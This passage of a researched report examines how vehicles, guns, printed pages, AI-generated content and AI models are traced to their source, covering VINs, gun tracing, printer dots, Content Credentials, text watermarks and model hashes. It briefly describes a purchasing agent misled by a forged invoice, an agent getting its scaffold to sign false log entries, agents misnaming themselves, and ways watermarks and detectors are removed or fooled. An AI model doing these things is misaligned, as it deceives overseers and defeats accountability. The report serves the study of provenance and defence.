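Reed (1995), in *Thin Trail of Clues Led Police to Truck Rental Site, Suspects*, describes how the FBI got from there to a real name. Staff at the rental shop described the man, and agents showed a composite sketch of him at local restaurants and motels. A clerk at the Dreamland Motel thought it looked like a recent guest. The motel's register did not list a Kling, but a man with a Ryder truck had filled in a registration card as Tim McVeigh, with an address in Decker, Michigan, according to the FBI's (1995) record of an interview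 at the motel. This name could also have been false, but on 21 April a former colleague of McVeigh's called the FBI and said he was the man in the sketch.

Agents found McVeigh through a record that nobody had made for that purpose. When the FBI searched the national police database for his name, it saw that an officer in Oklahoma had recently looked it up. The officer, state trooper Charlie Hanger, had stopped McVeigh's car about 80 miles north of Oklahoma City on the morning of the bombing because it had no number plate, and had arrested him for carrying a concealed gun. Police could check which terminal a query had come from, and Reed suggests that this led federal agents to the county jail, where McVeigh had been for two days.

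The VIN narrowed the search to one shop and one customer. After that, investigators relied on people's memories and on records from a motel, a telephone hotline and a police computer. An AI account opened under a false name could be useful in the same way, because it would show when someone opened and used it, and investigators could compare those times with records held elsewhere.

The FBI had trouble with its own serial numbers in the same case. The US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General examined why prosecutors had not given McVeigh's lawyers 1,033 documents until May 2001, shortly before his scheduled execution. In 1995 each FBI field office numbered its own documents, so two offices could use the same number. The Oklahoma City task force gave each document a new, unique number when it arrived, but had no reliable way to tell how many documents had never arrived.

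The inspectors found no evidence that anyone had hidden the documents on purpose. They blamed human error and a poor filing system. An AI company could make the same mistake if it numbered its agents' messages only when they reached a central log. A message lost before it reached the log would then leave no gap in the numbering.

### Cloned cars and marked parts

A stolen car with its number filed off is hard to register or sell. Thieves can avoid this problem by cloning, which means giving the stolen car the valid number of another, usually similar, car. The number passes the check-digit test, and the registry returns a genuine record that belongs to the other car. That car's owner may receive fines incurred by the clone's driver, and a person who buys the clone in good faith may lose it when the police find out.

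Police can detect a clone when two records can't both be true, for instance if the same number turns up in two distant places within an hour. They can then examine both vehicles for signs of tampering. An undetected clone looks like an ordinary car in the records, so the true number of clones may be higher than the number detected.

Some US cars also carry identification numbers on major parts, so that police can trace the parts after a thief dismantles the car. The marks should make stolen parts harder to sell, but their effect on theft is hard to measure because electronic immobilisers spread around the same time.

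US law makes it a crime to traffic in vehicles or parts with unlawfully altered numbers. The Justice Department's *Proving Violations Of 18 U.S.C. 2321* suggests that prosecutors quote the false VIN in the indictment because it helps identify the car. Even a false number can therefore help connect a car to the records made while it carried that number.

### How police trace a gun

When police find a pistol at a shooting, they can send its details to the National Tracing Center of the US Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF). The center is the country's only facility for tracing crime guns, according to ATF's *Fact Sheet*. Staff use the markings on the pistol to identify its manufacturer or importer, whose records show which distributor received it. The distributor's records identify the shop that received it, and the shop's records name the person who bought it new.

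Each business keeps its own records. Some larger manufacturers, importers and wholesalers let the center search theirs online, but only by serial number, and the data stays with the company. A dealer that closes must send its records to the center within 30 days. The center scans these records and makes them searchable by serial number but not by name (Parsons, 2026, *ATF Proposal Would Make Older Crime Guns Untraceable*).

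A gun trace usually ends with the first retail buyer. In most states, only licensed manufacturers and dealers have to keep sales records, as The Smoking Gun's *ATF Publishes New Crime Gun Tracing Data for 2022* points out. If the buyer sells the gun privately or a burglar steals it, the records may stop years before it is used in a shooting.

Buyers can also hide who a gun is for. In a straw purchase, someone with a clean record passes the background check and buys a gun for another person. The recipient may be barred from owning one or may want to avoid a paper trail, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank that supports stricter gun laws. The dealer's form then names the straw buyer instead of the person who will own the gun.

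Tracing also depends on thousands of businesses keeping good records. In the 2025 fiscal year, ATF carried out 8,472 compliance inspections, when there were 127,739 licensed businesses and collectors. Just over half of the inspections found no violations. The most common violation, with 40,763 instances, was failing to keep accurate, complete or timely records of guns received and sold, according to ATF's *Fact Sheet* for that year.

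### How often a trace helps

ATF received 654,879 trace requests in the 2025 fiscal year, but that figure doesn't show how many traces reached a named buyer. In October 2026, ATF (2026) said that roughly 75% of requests produce a useful lead, which may be a name, a location or a connection to another crime. The Smoking Gun reports that ATF traced 98% of the crime guns recovered in 2022 to the state where someone first bought them. Knowing the state is much less useful to a detective than knowing the buyer.

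Some gun traces lead directly to the offender. After a gunman killed seven people at a parade in Highland Park, Illinois, in July 2022, ATF traced the gun left at the scene to Robert Crimo III, whom investigators had not known about. They arrested him within hours.

In other cases, investigators had to combine the trace with other information. After the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in Butler, Pennsylvania, in July 2024, the trace led to the rifle's original buyer, but agents needed further intelligence to identify the gunman. After a mass shooting in Los Angeles County in January 2023, a search of California's own system found no result for a gun from the scene. ATF's trace identified a suspect, and investigators then learned from vehicle records which vehicle to look for. ATF chose these cases to show that its tracing center works, so they are weak evidence of how a typical trace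 goes.

ATF also measures the time between a gun's first retail sale and its recovery in connection with a crime. The U.S. Department of Justice gives a median of 4.2 years for 2017 and 2.9 years for 2023. In between, the median fell to 2.1 years in 2021 and then rose again, according to a summary by Suzuki Law Offices. The average was higher than the median, at 6.34 years in 2022, because some guns are decades old when police recover them. Everytown Research (2025), the research arm of a group that campaigns for stricter gun laws, calculates that half of the more than 1.7 million crime guns traced from 2019 to 2023 had been sold within the previous three years.

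Investigators look for short intervals between a gun's sale and its recovery at a crime scene because they may indicate trafficking. The Justice Department takes the falling median as evidence that trafficking has increased. But a surge in legal sales could also lower the median, because more of the guns in circulation, including those that thieves steal, would be new.

### Guns with no readable number

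Some criminals remove or alter a gun's serial number. An ATF programme uses forensic methods to identify these guns, and it sometimes succeeds because stamping a number also affects the metal underneath. ATF's statistical summary for fiscal year 2025 doesn't include the number of such guns that police recovered.

Other guns never had a serial number. People can make them at home from kits, from unfinished parts or with a 3D printer. ATF calls these privately made firearms, also known as ghost guns. Police recovered 92,702 of them between 2017 and 2023 and submitted them for tracing. Everytown Research (2026) puts this at 4% of all traced crime guns, while Weingarten (2025), in *ATF Data Reveals PMFs Account for a Fraction of Firearm Traces*, published by a gun-rights group, puts it at 3.2%. The lower figure is closer to the 3.1% implied by ATF's count of 2,959,257 guns recovered in those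 years and submitted for tracing.

The share has been growing. Weingarten reports that it reached 5.4% in 2023, and that privately made guns were associated with only 1.5% of gun homicides from 2017 to 2023. All these figures depend on police submitting the guns. Some officers may not submit a gun that has no number to look up, so the true share could be higher.

In 2022 ATF issued a rule that treats some gun kits and unfinished parts as firearms. Companies that sell them must have a licence, mark them with serial numbers and run background checks. Opponents argued that the Gun Control Act of 1968 gave ATF no authority over such products. In March 2025, in *Bondi v. VanDerStok*, the Supreme Court rejected that challenge 7–2, holding that the Act covers at least some of them.

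The Court did not decide whether the rule violates the constitutional right to bear arms. In August 2026 a federal judge in Texas held that it does, because it conflicts with a tradition of making guns at home that dates to colonial times, according to Law360's *ATF's Ghost Gun Rule Found Unconstitutional By Texas Judge*.

According to TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally...* (2026), the judge permanently barred ATF from enforcing the disputed provisions against the company Defense Distributed and members of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights organisation. The order covers no one else, but it includes people who join the foundation later, so a gun maker could presumably gain protection by joining.

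Even if the rule were fully enforced, some guns would have no serial numbers. It relies on companies that sell kits and parts, and someone who prints a gun from a downloaded file may not need to buy a regulated part.

### Why there is no central register of gun owners

Four provisions of US federal law prevent the government from creating a general register of gun owners, according to Parsons. Gun-rights groups fear that officials would eventually use one to confiscate guns. Parsons, who writes for an outlet run by Everytown, considers this fear scaremongering. Federal law does require registration for a narrow class of weapons, including machine guns and silencers. ATF processed registrations covering about 5.8 million of them in the 2025 fiscal year.

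Supporters of a wider register can argue that it would fill gaps in tracing. Police could find a gun's owner with a single search instead of contacting a chain of companies. If private sellers also had to report sales, the register would list a more recent owner. It might also help police notice straw buyers, since someone who bought twenty pistols from ten shops would appear twenty times under one name. Dealers must already report a customer who buys two or more handguns within five business days, but a shop can't see what the same person has bought elsewhere.

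Opponents reply that criminals would not register their guns, so the register would mainly list people who obey the law. They are partly right, but most traced guns were first sold legally, and a straw buyer's name at least gives detectives someone to question. The fear of confiscation is harder to dismiss. A search by serial number starts with one gun that police have recovered, whereas a search by name could show every gun a person owns even if no crime has taken place. A government that wanted to collect guns would need that list.

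The ban on searching by name is a compromise between these positions. It lets police trace a gun to a buyer but makes it hard to look up a person's guns. Opponents can reasonably object that ATF already holds the records of closed dealers, and a future Congress could change the law to let officials search them by name.

Both sides still argue over how long dealers should keep their records. Parsons warns that ATF's 2026 proposal on this could hinder roughly 50,000 traces a year (about 8% of the requests ATF received in fiscal year 2025), mostly of older guns. AI companies similarly have to decide whether people may search their logs by account as well as by incident, and for how long.

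### Why software is harder to number

A numbering scheme for AI agents, like the one for VINs, could prevent two developers from issuing the same identifier and let investigators interpret each part of it. Gun tracing suggests that the records needn't all be in one database if each company answers requests for its records. Like a rental agreement or a gun dealer's form, an AI account would still lead investigators only to the person who signed for it, who may have lied or acted for somebody else.

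People can copy software perfectly, unlike cars or guns. If a thief copies the furniture company's purchasing agent, including its number D-417, both copies will put D-417 on their payment requests. Police who find two cars with the same VIN can examine the metal to work out which is the clone, but two identical copies of a program have no differences to examine, and their hashes are identical too. A hash can show which version of a program someone ran, much as the first 11 characters of a VIN show a car's maker, features, year and factory. But the file contains no equivalent of the last six characters, which identify the individual car.

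A developer could put a different number in every copy it supplies, but anyone who controlled a copy could delete or replace the number, because it would be data like the rest of the file. When someone scrapes the number off a gun, police can see from the damaged patch that there was one, and a laboratory may be able to recover it. Deleting the number from a file leaves no such trace in the new file. To tell two copies apart, an investigator would have to look outside the software, at the machines the copies ran on, the accounts that paid for those machines and the keys the copies used.

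A missing identifier also attracts less attention on software than on a car. Hanger stopped McVeigh because his car had no plate, and every car on the road is supposed to have one. Websites receive requests from unidentified programs all day, and most have no reason to suspect one more. An agent's operator would risk little by removing its identifier unless banks, websites and other services began to refuse requests without one.

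Software can also leave less evidence behind than a truck. The truck axle in Oklahoma City survived an explosion that destroyed much of a large building, but a container reset was enough to wipe the recent history of some of OpenAI's agents.

An AI company that runs a model on its own servers has an advantage over a gun maker because it handles every request and can record the time and account for each use. A gun maker has no further contact with a pistol after selling it, and a trace of the pistol can't show who fired it. The AI company loses this advantage if it publishes the model's weights, because people can then run and alter the model on their own computers without an account.

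## Do marks on printed pages and digital media lead back to their source?

Many colour laser printers put their serial number on every page they print, in dots too faint to notice, whereas a gun's serial number stays on the gun. Camera makers and AI companies now attach comparable marks to pictures, video and text. An investigator might use such a mark to trace the forged invoice that misled the furniture company's purchasing agent, though not the payment. As with cars and guns, the mark leads to a person only if someone has recorded who was using the device or program.

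### What the yellow dots encode

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, says governments secretly arranged printer tracking with manufacturers because they wanted to investigate counterfeit money. Researchers at the Technical University of Dresden asked companies about the yellow tracking dots, and most declined to comment, according to the university's *Yellow dots identify printers* (2018).

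In 2005 the EFF decoded the dot pattern from one line of printers, the Xerox DocuColor. Volunteers sent in sample pages, and the team also printed the same page repeatedly on one machine. Tom's Hardware's *Electronic Frontier Foundation decodes printer tracking dots* reports that the right-hand part of the dot grid stayed the same from page to page, while other parts changed in small steps. The fixed part contained the printer's serial number, and the changing parts contained the date and time.

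EFF's *DocuColor Tracking Dot Decoding Guide* explains how to read the grid, which has 15 columns and 8 rows and repeats across the whole page. The top row and the left-hand column help to catch reading errors. In each of the other columns, the seven lower positions stand for 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the reader adds up the positions that have a dot. An eight-digit serial number takes four columns, with two digits in each. The guide's example, 00654321, looks like this:

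| Digits | Positions with a dot | Dots | Extra dot in the top row? | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | none | 0 | Yes | 1 |
| 65 | 64, 1 | 2 | Yes | 3 |
| 43 | 32, 8, 2, 1 | 4 | Yes | 5 |
| 21 | 16, 4, 1 | 3 | No | 3 |

The extra dot makes the number of dots in every column odd, and the left-hand column does the same for the rows. If someone misses one dot, its column and row will both have an even number, and the missing dot must be where they cross. The check digit in a vehicle identification number can reveal a similar mistake but not where it is. Neither the extra dots nor the check digit protects against forgery.

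In a much broader 2018 study, *Forensic Analysis and Anonymisation of Printed Documents*, the Dresden researchers Richter, Escher and colleagues developed software that extracts the dots automatically. According to Sophos, a security company, they examined 1,286 prints from 141 printers by 18 manufacturers and found four pattern formats in all. The Register's *German researchers defeat printers' doc-tracking dots* (2018) describes all four as previously undiscovered, but the paper's abstract mentions only one new pattern.

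Pages from Brother, Samsung and Tektronix printers seemed to carry no tracking codes. However, the EFF obtained documents about a later technique that slightly rearranges the dots a printer would print anyway, so these pages may still be traceable. Without a deliberate mark, examiners must rely on natural quirks in the printing, and Richter and colleagues note that these usually identify only the printer's model.

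### The six people who printed the report

In May 2017 Reality Winner, a contractor at the US National Security Agency (NSA), printed a top-secret report on Russian hacking and mailed it to The Intercept, a news site. The Intercept published scans of the pages in early June, and readers soon found yellow dots on them. Errata Security (2017), a security firm's blog, reproduced a decoding that gave the printing time as 6:20 on 9 May and the printer's serial number as 5429535218. Fortune (2017) splits the same digits into a model number, 54, and a serial number, 29535218.

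The FBI told the court that print records and emails led to Winner. Many accounts, including TU Dresden's announcement of its study, instead repeat reports that the dots identified her. According to *Affidavit in Support of Application for Arrest Warrant* (Garrick, 2017), the news outlet contacted the agency on 30 May about its planned story and gave it a copy of the document. The pages looked creased, which suggested that someone had printed them and carried them out by hand. The agency's records showed that six people had printed the report. It searched their desk computers and found that only Winner had exchanged emails with the outlet. On 3 June Garrick, an FBI agent, spoke to her at home, and she admitted taking the report and mailing it.

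The emails were weak evidence, since BuzzFeed News' *A Federal Government Contractor Has Been Charged With Leaking To The Intercept* reports that they concerned a request for a podcast transcript. Before the confession, the case described in the affidavit therefore rested mainly on a list of six names. Garrick does not mention the dots, and the EFF thought they might have played no part. But the agency had its copy several days before publication, so it could have read the dots without telling the court.

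Even if it did, the dots could have identified only the printer and the time of printing. To identify the person, it would also have needed a log of who was using that printer, which Robert Graham of Errata Security thought the NSA almost certainly had. The agency's records of who had printed the report were enough, because so few people had. The dots would have been much more useful if six thousand employees had printed it.

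Similarly, an AI company that keeps its users' conversations may be able to find the one that produced a particular fake photograph or threatening letter by searching for the content, without needing a mark. The mark would be more useful to an outsider who doesn't know which company to ask.

### How Content Credentials work

In principle, anyone who can print yellow dots can forge another printer's pattern. A newer system called Content Credentials tries to prevent this kind of forgery with digital signatures. It comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose steering committee includes Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

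Suppose a customer asks the furniture company for a refund and sends a photograph of a broken table, which she has made with an AI image generator. If the generator supports Content Credentials, it will have attached a record known as a manifest. C2PA (2025) explains what goes into one, and the process runs roughly like this:

1. The generator writes a set of assertions, which are statements about the file. One of them must list actions, such as "created" or "edited". Others can give details such as the time or the prompt.
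2. It computes a hash of the picture and adds it as another compulsory assertion. This ties the manifest to that exact picture.
3. It lists the assertions in a claim and signs the claim with a secret key. The assertions, the claim and the signature together form the manifest.
4. It can also ask an outside time-stamping service to sign the current time, which shows that the picture and manifest already existed then.
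5. It stores the manifest in the image file.

When the company receives the picture, a checking program compares the picture's hash with the one in the manifest and checks the signature with the generator's public key.

To identify who made a valid signature, the program reads the certificate that comes with it, a signed document that ties a public key to its holder. The program also checks that the authority that issued the certificate is on C2PA's trust list. According to C2PA, a product has to pass an evaluation and its maker has to sign a legal agreement to get such a certificate. An interim list was used in the early years, but C2PA froze it on 1 January 2026, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes the standard.

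The record can survive editing. If the customer crops the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program signs a new manifest and includes the original picture as an "ingredient", along with the original's manifest, so people can trace the picture's history. Under C2PA's specification, people can also remove an assertion for privacy, but the claim must declare the removal.

The history can still have gaps. If someone edits the picture in a program that ignores Content Credentials and then opens it in one that supports them, the second program can sign the result without a record of the earlier edit. C2PA accepts this and argues that people can still trust the file if they trust the latest signer.

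Content Credentials can verify that a signer made a claim, but not that the claim is true, as C2PA states. A camera can correctly sign a photograph of a staged accident, and a dishonest signer can sign a false statement. The furniture company would learn from a valid manifest which AI product is claimed to have made the picture. It would learn almost nothing from a missing manifest, because most genuine photographs don't have one either.

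### The camera that signed a picture it had not taken

In August 2025 Nikon added Content Credentials to its Z6 III camera. On 4 September, eight days after the update, it confirmed a fault that let the camera sign a picture it hadn't taken. Adam Horshack, the photographer who discovered the fault, later got his own camera to sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying a passenger plane, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025).

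Nikon suspended the service and revoked every certificate it had issued. Photographers lost the credentials on their genuine pictures too, because nobody could tell those from fakes by the signature. But cameras that already had a certificate could keep signing until their owners next connected them to Nikon's online service.

Worse, the checking tools available at the time did not look for revoked certificates unless the user told them to, so they accepted the picture of the pug. When Horshack switched the check on, the picture failed, as it should have. Nikon couldn't fix this itself because other people maintained the tools.

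A time stamp would not have solved the Nikon problem. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative, a trusted time stamp lets a checker confirm that a signature was made before the signer's certificate expired or was revoked. If a thief steals a camera in June, for example, pictures time-stamped in May can still be trusted. But the Nikon fault was there from the day the service started, so an early date was no reassurance.

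The same could happen to signed records of what AI agents do. If an agent gets its scaffold to sign false entries, the operator may have to doubt every entry from that version, including the true ones.

### How software detects a watermark

A manifest is stored alongside the picture in its file, so the two can be separated. A watermark is a hidden pattern in the content itself. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), by Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, describes a well-known method for text. A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time, and usually has several reasonable choices. Before each choice, the software uses a secret key and the previous word to divide the vocabulary at random into a green half and a red half. It then makes the model more likely to choose green words. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can count the green words.

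Someone who writes without the key will hit green about half the time, by luck. Suppose a watermarked model manages 70%. In a 200-word text, that gives 140 green words where luck would give about 100. The chance of getting at least 140 heads in 200 coin tosses is about 1 in 130 million, so the detector can be confident. With shorter texts, the same 70% means much less:

| Words in the text | Green words | Chance that unmarked text has at least as many |
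|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 1 in 17 |
| 50 | 35 | 1 in 300 |
| 100 | 70 | 1 in 25,000 |
| 200 | 140 | 1 in 130 million |

A false positive occurs when a detector flags text that has no watermark. If an email company checked a million unwatermarked 50-word messages and flagged every one with 35 or more green words, it would wrongly flag about 3,300 of them. Requiring more green words would reduce these errors, but the company would then miss more of the watermarked messages. The estimate assumes that each word has an independent 50% chance of being green. Repeated phrases break that assumption, so a well-designed detector counts each repeated phrase only once.

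The method works only if the text is long enough and the model can choose between different words. After "The capital of France is", a model will write "Paris" whether that word is green or red. This rules out watermarks for much of what agents do. The purchasing agent's request to transfer €38,000 contains an amount, an account number and a few fixed labels, and changing any of them to a green alternative would break the payment. A sentence that a forger plants in an invoice might be only 15 words long, which is too short to test reliably even if an AI system wrote it.

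Images have more room for a watermark than text does, because the generator can make tiny changes to thousands of pixels according to a secret pattern, which a detector then looks for. Google's SynthID marks pictures from the company's image generators this way, and it marks text from Gemini with a method related to green words.

If a watermark contains an identifier, a checking program can also use it to recover a picture's lost manifest from an online store. C2PA has had a standard way of doing this since version 2.2, according to *SSL at the CAI OTS Forum 2026*, an account of an industry event by a company that sells certificates. The store is a kind of registry, and someone has to keep it running for as long as people may need it.

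### How well watermarks hold up

Removing a mark generally means producing a version of the content that looks or reads the same but lacks the mark. Forging one means putting a convincing mark on content that did not come from the source the mark identifies.

Ordinary editing weakens a text watermark. If someone replaces half of the 200 words with their own, the share of green words falls from 70% to about 60%. About one in 350 unmarked texts would have a share at least that high by chance. In practice the watermark may weaken more, because each replaced word also changes the green list for the next word.

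A longer text can make up for some of this. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested their method on passages that people had thoroughly reworded. They needed 800 tokens (words or parts of words) on average to detect the watermark, with a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. That is roughly 600 words, so the method might work on a reworded essay but not on a reworded email.

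Image watermarks have done badly against experts who try to remove them. In a 2024 contest at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, the winning team removed 95.7% of the watermarks with little loss of image quality, according to *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (2025). Most people who share a fake picture won't go to that trouble, so watermarks may still catch them.

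In August 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, looked for AI-content detectors from 13 companies. It found six and fooled five of them. The result is worse for investigators than the laboratory figures suggest, because the other seven companies had no detector.

### What happens to the marks on social media

Even when a mark survives in a file, viewers may never see it. Between 2025 and 2026, Indicator twice tested whether social media platforms label AI content. In October 2025 it published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169, about a third. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own AI tool, while Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

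Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Its second audit found improvement everywhere except Instagram:

| Platform | Share of AI content labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | about 50% |
| TikTok | about a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) |

The results depended on the platform, the tool that made the content and the device used to upload it. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models, according to the IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry. Meta's AI tool did not seem to attach Content Credentials, although Meta helps to run C2PA. It used a simpler IPTC field that describes how a picture was made. Instagram recognised some of these pictures, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed them.

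In 2025, The Washington Post uploaded a video with Content Credentials to several platforms to test whether the credentials would survive. None of the platforms kept the credentials or let users see them. Only YouTube disclosed that the video wasn't real, in a description that viewers had to click to open.

Police may be able to get provenance data that viewers can't see. Andy Parsons, who works on Content Credentials at Adobe, told Indicator that many platforms read this data but sometimes use it only internally. If a platform keeps what it read at upload, police could ask for it later, even though the public copy of the video no longer contains it.

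Advertisers rarely disclose that they used AI. Resemble AI, a company that sells deepfake detection, examined Facebook and Instagram advertisements from 509 brands in 2026. Its software flagged 3,379 of roughly 37,000 files as containing AI media, and only two of the flagged files disclosed it, according to Rijo (2026), in *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*. Some of the flags may be wrong. A false positive rate of 1% would account for more than 300 of them, but the disclosure rate among the rest would still be close to zero.

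Meta tightened its rules on 2 December 2026. Instagram now expects creators to do more of the labelling themselves (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*), and Facebook will limit the reach of AI content that lacks a label (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook expands AI disclosures*). These rules may improve the figures for honest creators, but they are unlikely to help much with fraudsters, who have every reason not to label their fakes.

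### Marks that name a tool and marks that name a user

Most of the marks on AI content identify a product or a company, and very few identify the person who used it:

| Mark | Where it appears | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow dots | Pages from many colour laser printers | The printer, with date and time |
| IPTC source field | Pictures from Meta AI | The kind of source, such as AI |
| SynthID watermark | Pictures and text from Google's AI tools | Google's AI tools |
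| Content Credentials signed by a generator | Pictures and videos from Google and OpenAI | The product that signed |
| Content Credentials with a personal name | Pictures from some Nikon cameras and Adobe programs | A person, if the name is genuine |

A tool mark on the customer's picture of the broken table would settle the most important question, whether the photograph is real. It would not prove that the customer made the picture, since she could have received it from someone else. It also would not usually identify the exact model, which investigators may have to work out from how the product behaves.

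Naming a user takes an extra step. According to Nikon's manual, its cameras can record the photographer along with the camera and the time. Adobe, whose programs include AI image tools, lets creators attach their names to their work. A name typed in by a camera's owner proves little. The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* describes a stronger version, in which the holder of a separate credential signs a statement connecting a named person or organisation to the file. That signature is independent of the one made by the camera or program.

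People add their names to pictures to get credit, so names are most likely to be missing from the pictures police need to trace. The AI company's account records are usually a more useful link between a harmful picture and a person. The company could put a random number in each picture and privately record which account received it. Strangers would learn nothing from the number, but the company could look up the account if a court ordered it to.

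### What the EU and California require

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output, including text, images, audio and video, so that software can detect it as artificial. Anyone who uses AI to make deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial. So must anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. These duties began on 2 August 2026, but an amendment gave providers of generators already on the market until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks.

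The Act doesn't require the mark to name a user or even a product. A mark that showed only "made by AI" could meet the wording of Article 50 but still leave an investigator with thousands of possible sources.

California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, is more helpful for tracing content to its source. It covers generators of images, video and audio with more than a million monthly users. Providers must put a hidden disclosure in each file with their name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. They must also offer a free tool that detects their own content. Because of the size threshold, some of the companies for which Indicator found no detector may not be breaking the law.

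From 1 January 2027, large platforms in California will have to show users the provenance data that comes with a file, and must not knowingly remove it if they can avoid doing so. From 2028, makers of cameras and other recording devices will have to let users add such data. If platforms comply, far more marks should survive upload than in the audits so far.

The unique identifier could work much like D-417, the number on the purchasing agent's payments. But the detection tool must not reveal personal information, and the Act does not require the company to record which account received which identifier. A company could therefore number every picture correctly and still be unable to tell the police who requested a particular one.

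## How can an investigator tell which model acted?

Suppose the furniture company's records show that its purchasing agent made the €38,000 payment. The records will probably identify the model only by a name such as "chat-latest", because a customer who uses a model on its developer's servers never sees the weights. To identify the exact weights, an investigator has to find out which model the name referred to on the day of the payment and whether the provider served that model.

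### Names that move to a new model

Some model names are aliases, which the developer can point at a newer version while customers go on using the same name. Other names stay with one version for good. It's hard to tell them apart by looking:

| Name | What a customer gets |
|---|---|
| chat-latest (OpenAI) | The latest model in ChatGPT |
| gpt-5.6 (OpenAI) | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| gemini-flash-latest (Google) | The newest release of Gemini Flash |
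| claude-sonnet-4-5 (Anthropic) | The newest dated version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 (Anthropic) | One fixed version |
| claude-sonnet-4-6 (Anthropic) | One fixed version |

OpenAI moved chat-latest to a new version on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026, according to its *Changelog*. If the purchasing agent used that name and paid the forged invoice on 6 October, the model behind the name changed the next day, long before the timber supplier asked for its money. The changelog doesn't give the exact versions, so the investigator would have to ask OpenAI. If the agent used one of Google's "latest" names instead, the furniture company might still have the email that Google sends customers two weeks before it changes the model.

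A fixed name is better evidence, but it identifies only part of the system. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that the weights behind a model ID never change. The company may still change the software around them, including the safety classifiers and the method for picking each word from the model's predictions. On 25 September, OpenAI fixed a fault that had made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna worse at understanding images, without changing either model's name. If the agent misread a scanned invoice on 24 September, the same model might read it correctly when an investigator tested it two days later.

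OpenAI has also sent a configuration code, called system_fingerprint, with some answers. The code represents the combination of weights, infrastructure and other settings, and OpenAI says it also changes when customers change their request settings. A new code therefore doesn't show that the weights changed. In *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, an old post on OpenAI's forum, a user reports getting two different codes from one GPT-3.5 model in four requests. OpenAI's *Chat* reference page now marks the code as deprecated, so investigators may see it less often.

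The provider reports all these names and codes itself, so a reseller that forwards requests to other companies can put any model name in its answers.

### Hashes and signatures of the weights

A hash of the weights identifies a model much more precisely than a name. SHA-256, a common hash method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. If an investigator hashes the model files on a seized computer and gets the same 64 characters that the developer's published files produce, the two sets are identical for all practical purposes. A developer that keeps its weights secret can still publish their hash, because nobody can work out the weights from the hash. A court-appointed expert could later hash the company's stored copy and check whether it is the model the company released.

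A hash doesn't show who made the files, so developers have begun to sign them. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signing standard from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. The developer lists every file in the model's folder with its hash and signs the list, so a single signature covers the weights, settings and any other files.

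The chip maker NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue this way. Operators must still set up their own servers to check the signatures, according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026). Without that check, a signed file on disk shows which model the purchasing agent's operator downloaded, but the agent may have run on a different one.

### Why a compressed copy loses the link

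A hash can match a model only to exact copies of it. For example, the SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Changing one of a model's billions of weights also changes its hash completely. The new model may behave exactly like the old one, but its hash doesn't show that the two are related.

People often change models for ordinary reasons, such as compressing one to fit on a laptop by storing each weight less precisely. A weight of 0.237 might become 0.25, the nearest of the 16 values that the compressed format allows for that group of weights. The developer's signature doesn't cover the compressed file, and *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that every such change requires new hashes and a new signature. The person who compressed the model can sign the result, but that signature only shows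 who published the file and doesn't prove that it is a faithful copy of the original.

An investigator could try to link a compressed model to its original by compressing the original again and comparing the hashes. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) checked whether this is possible for 198 of the most-downloaded collections of compressed models on Hugging Face. The original weights and any calibration data were available for up to 148 of them. But none of the 198 recorded everything needed to repeat the compression, because the file format has no place for details of the software build.

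Liu and Tsai then tried to recreate eight compressed files from four of these collections. Using only the information on the models' web pages, they succeeded with one. They got seven exact matches after adding two missing details: the precision used for each part of the model and the way the software rounded. Some processors round once after multiplying and adding, while others round after each step, and this difference can change which of the 16 values a weight gets. An exact match is therefore excellent evidence of where a file came from, but a failed match proves little because the investigator may be missing one of these details.

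### Testing whether a provider serves the model it claims

If the investigator can't access the weights, the model's behaviour is the next best evidence. Asking the model for its name doesn't work, as shown by the agents in Tencent's sandbox that called themselves Claude. Statistical tests are harder to fool, and they are needed. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) cites an earlier audit in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models gave answers that did not fit the original weights.

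*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for providers that secretly send some requests to a cheaper model. The auditor needs a copy of the claimed model, and uses it to measure how surprising each answer is. A word that the model thought unlikely counts as more surprising. Each answer then gets a score:

score = (surprise measured − surprise expected) ÷ standard deviation

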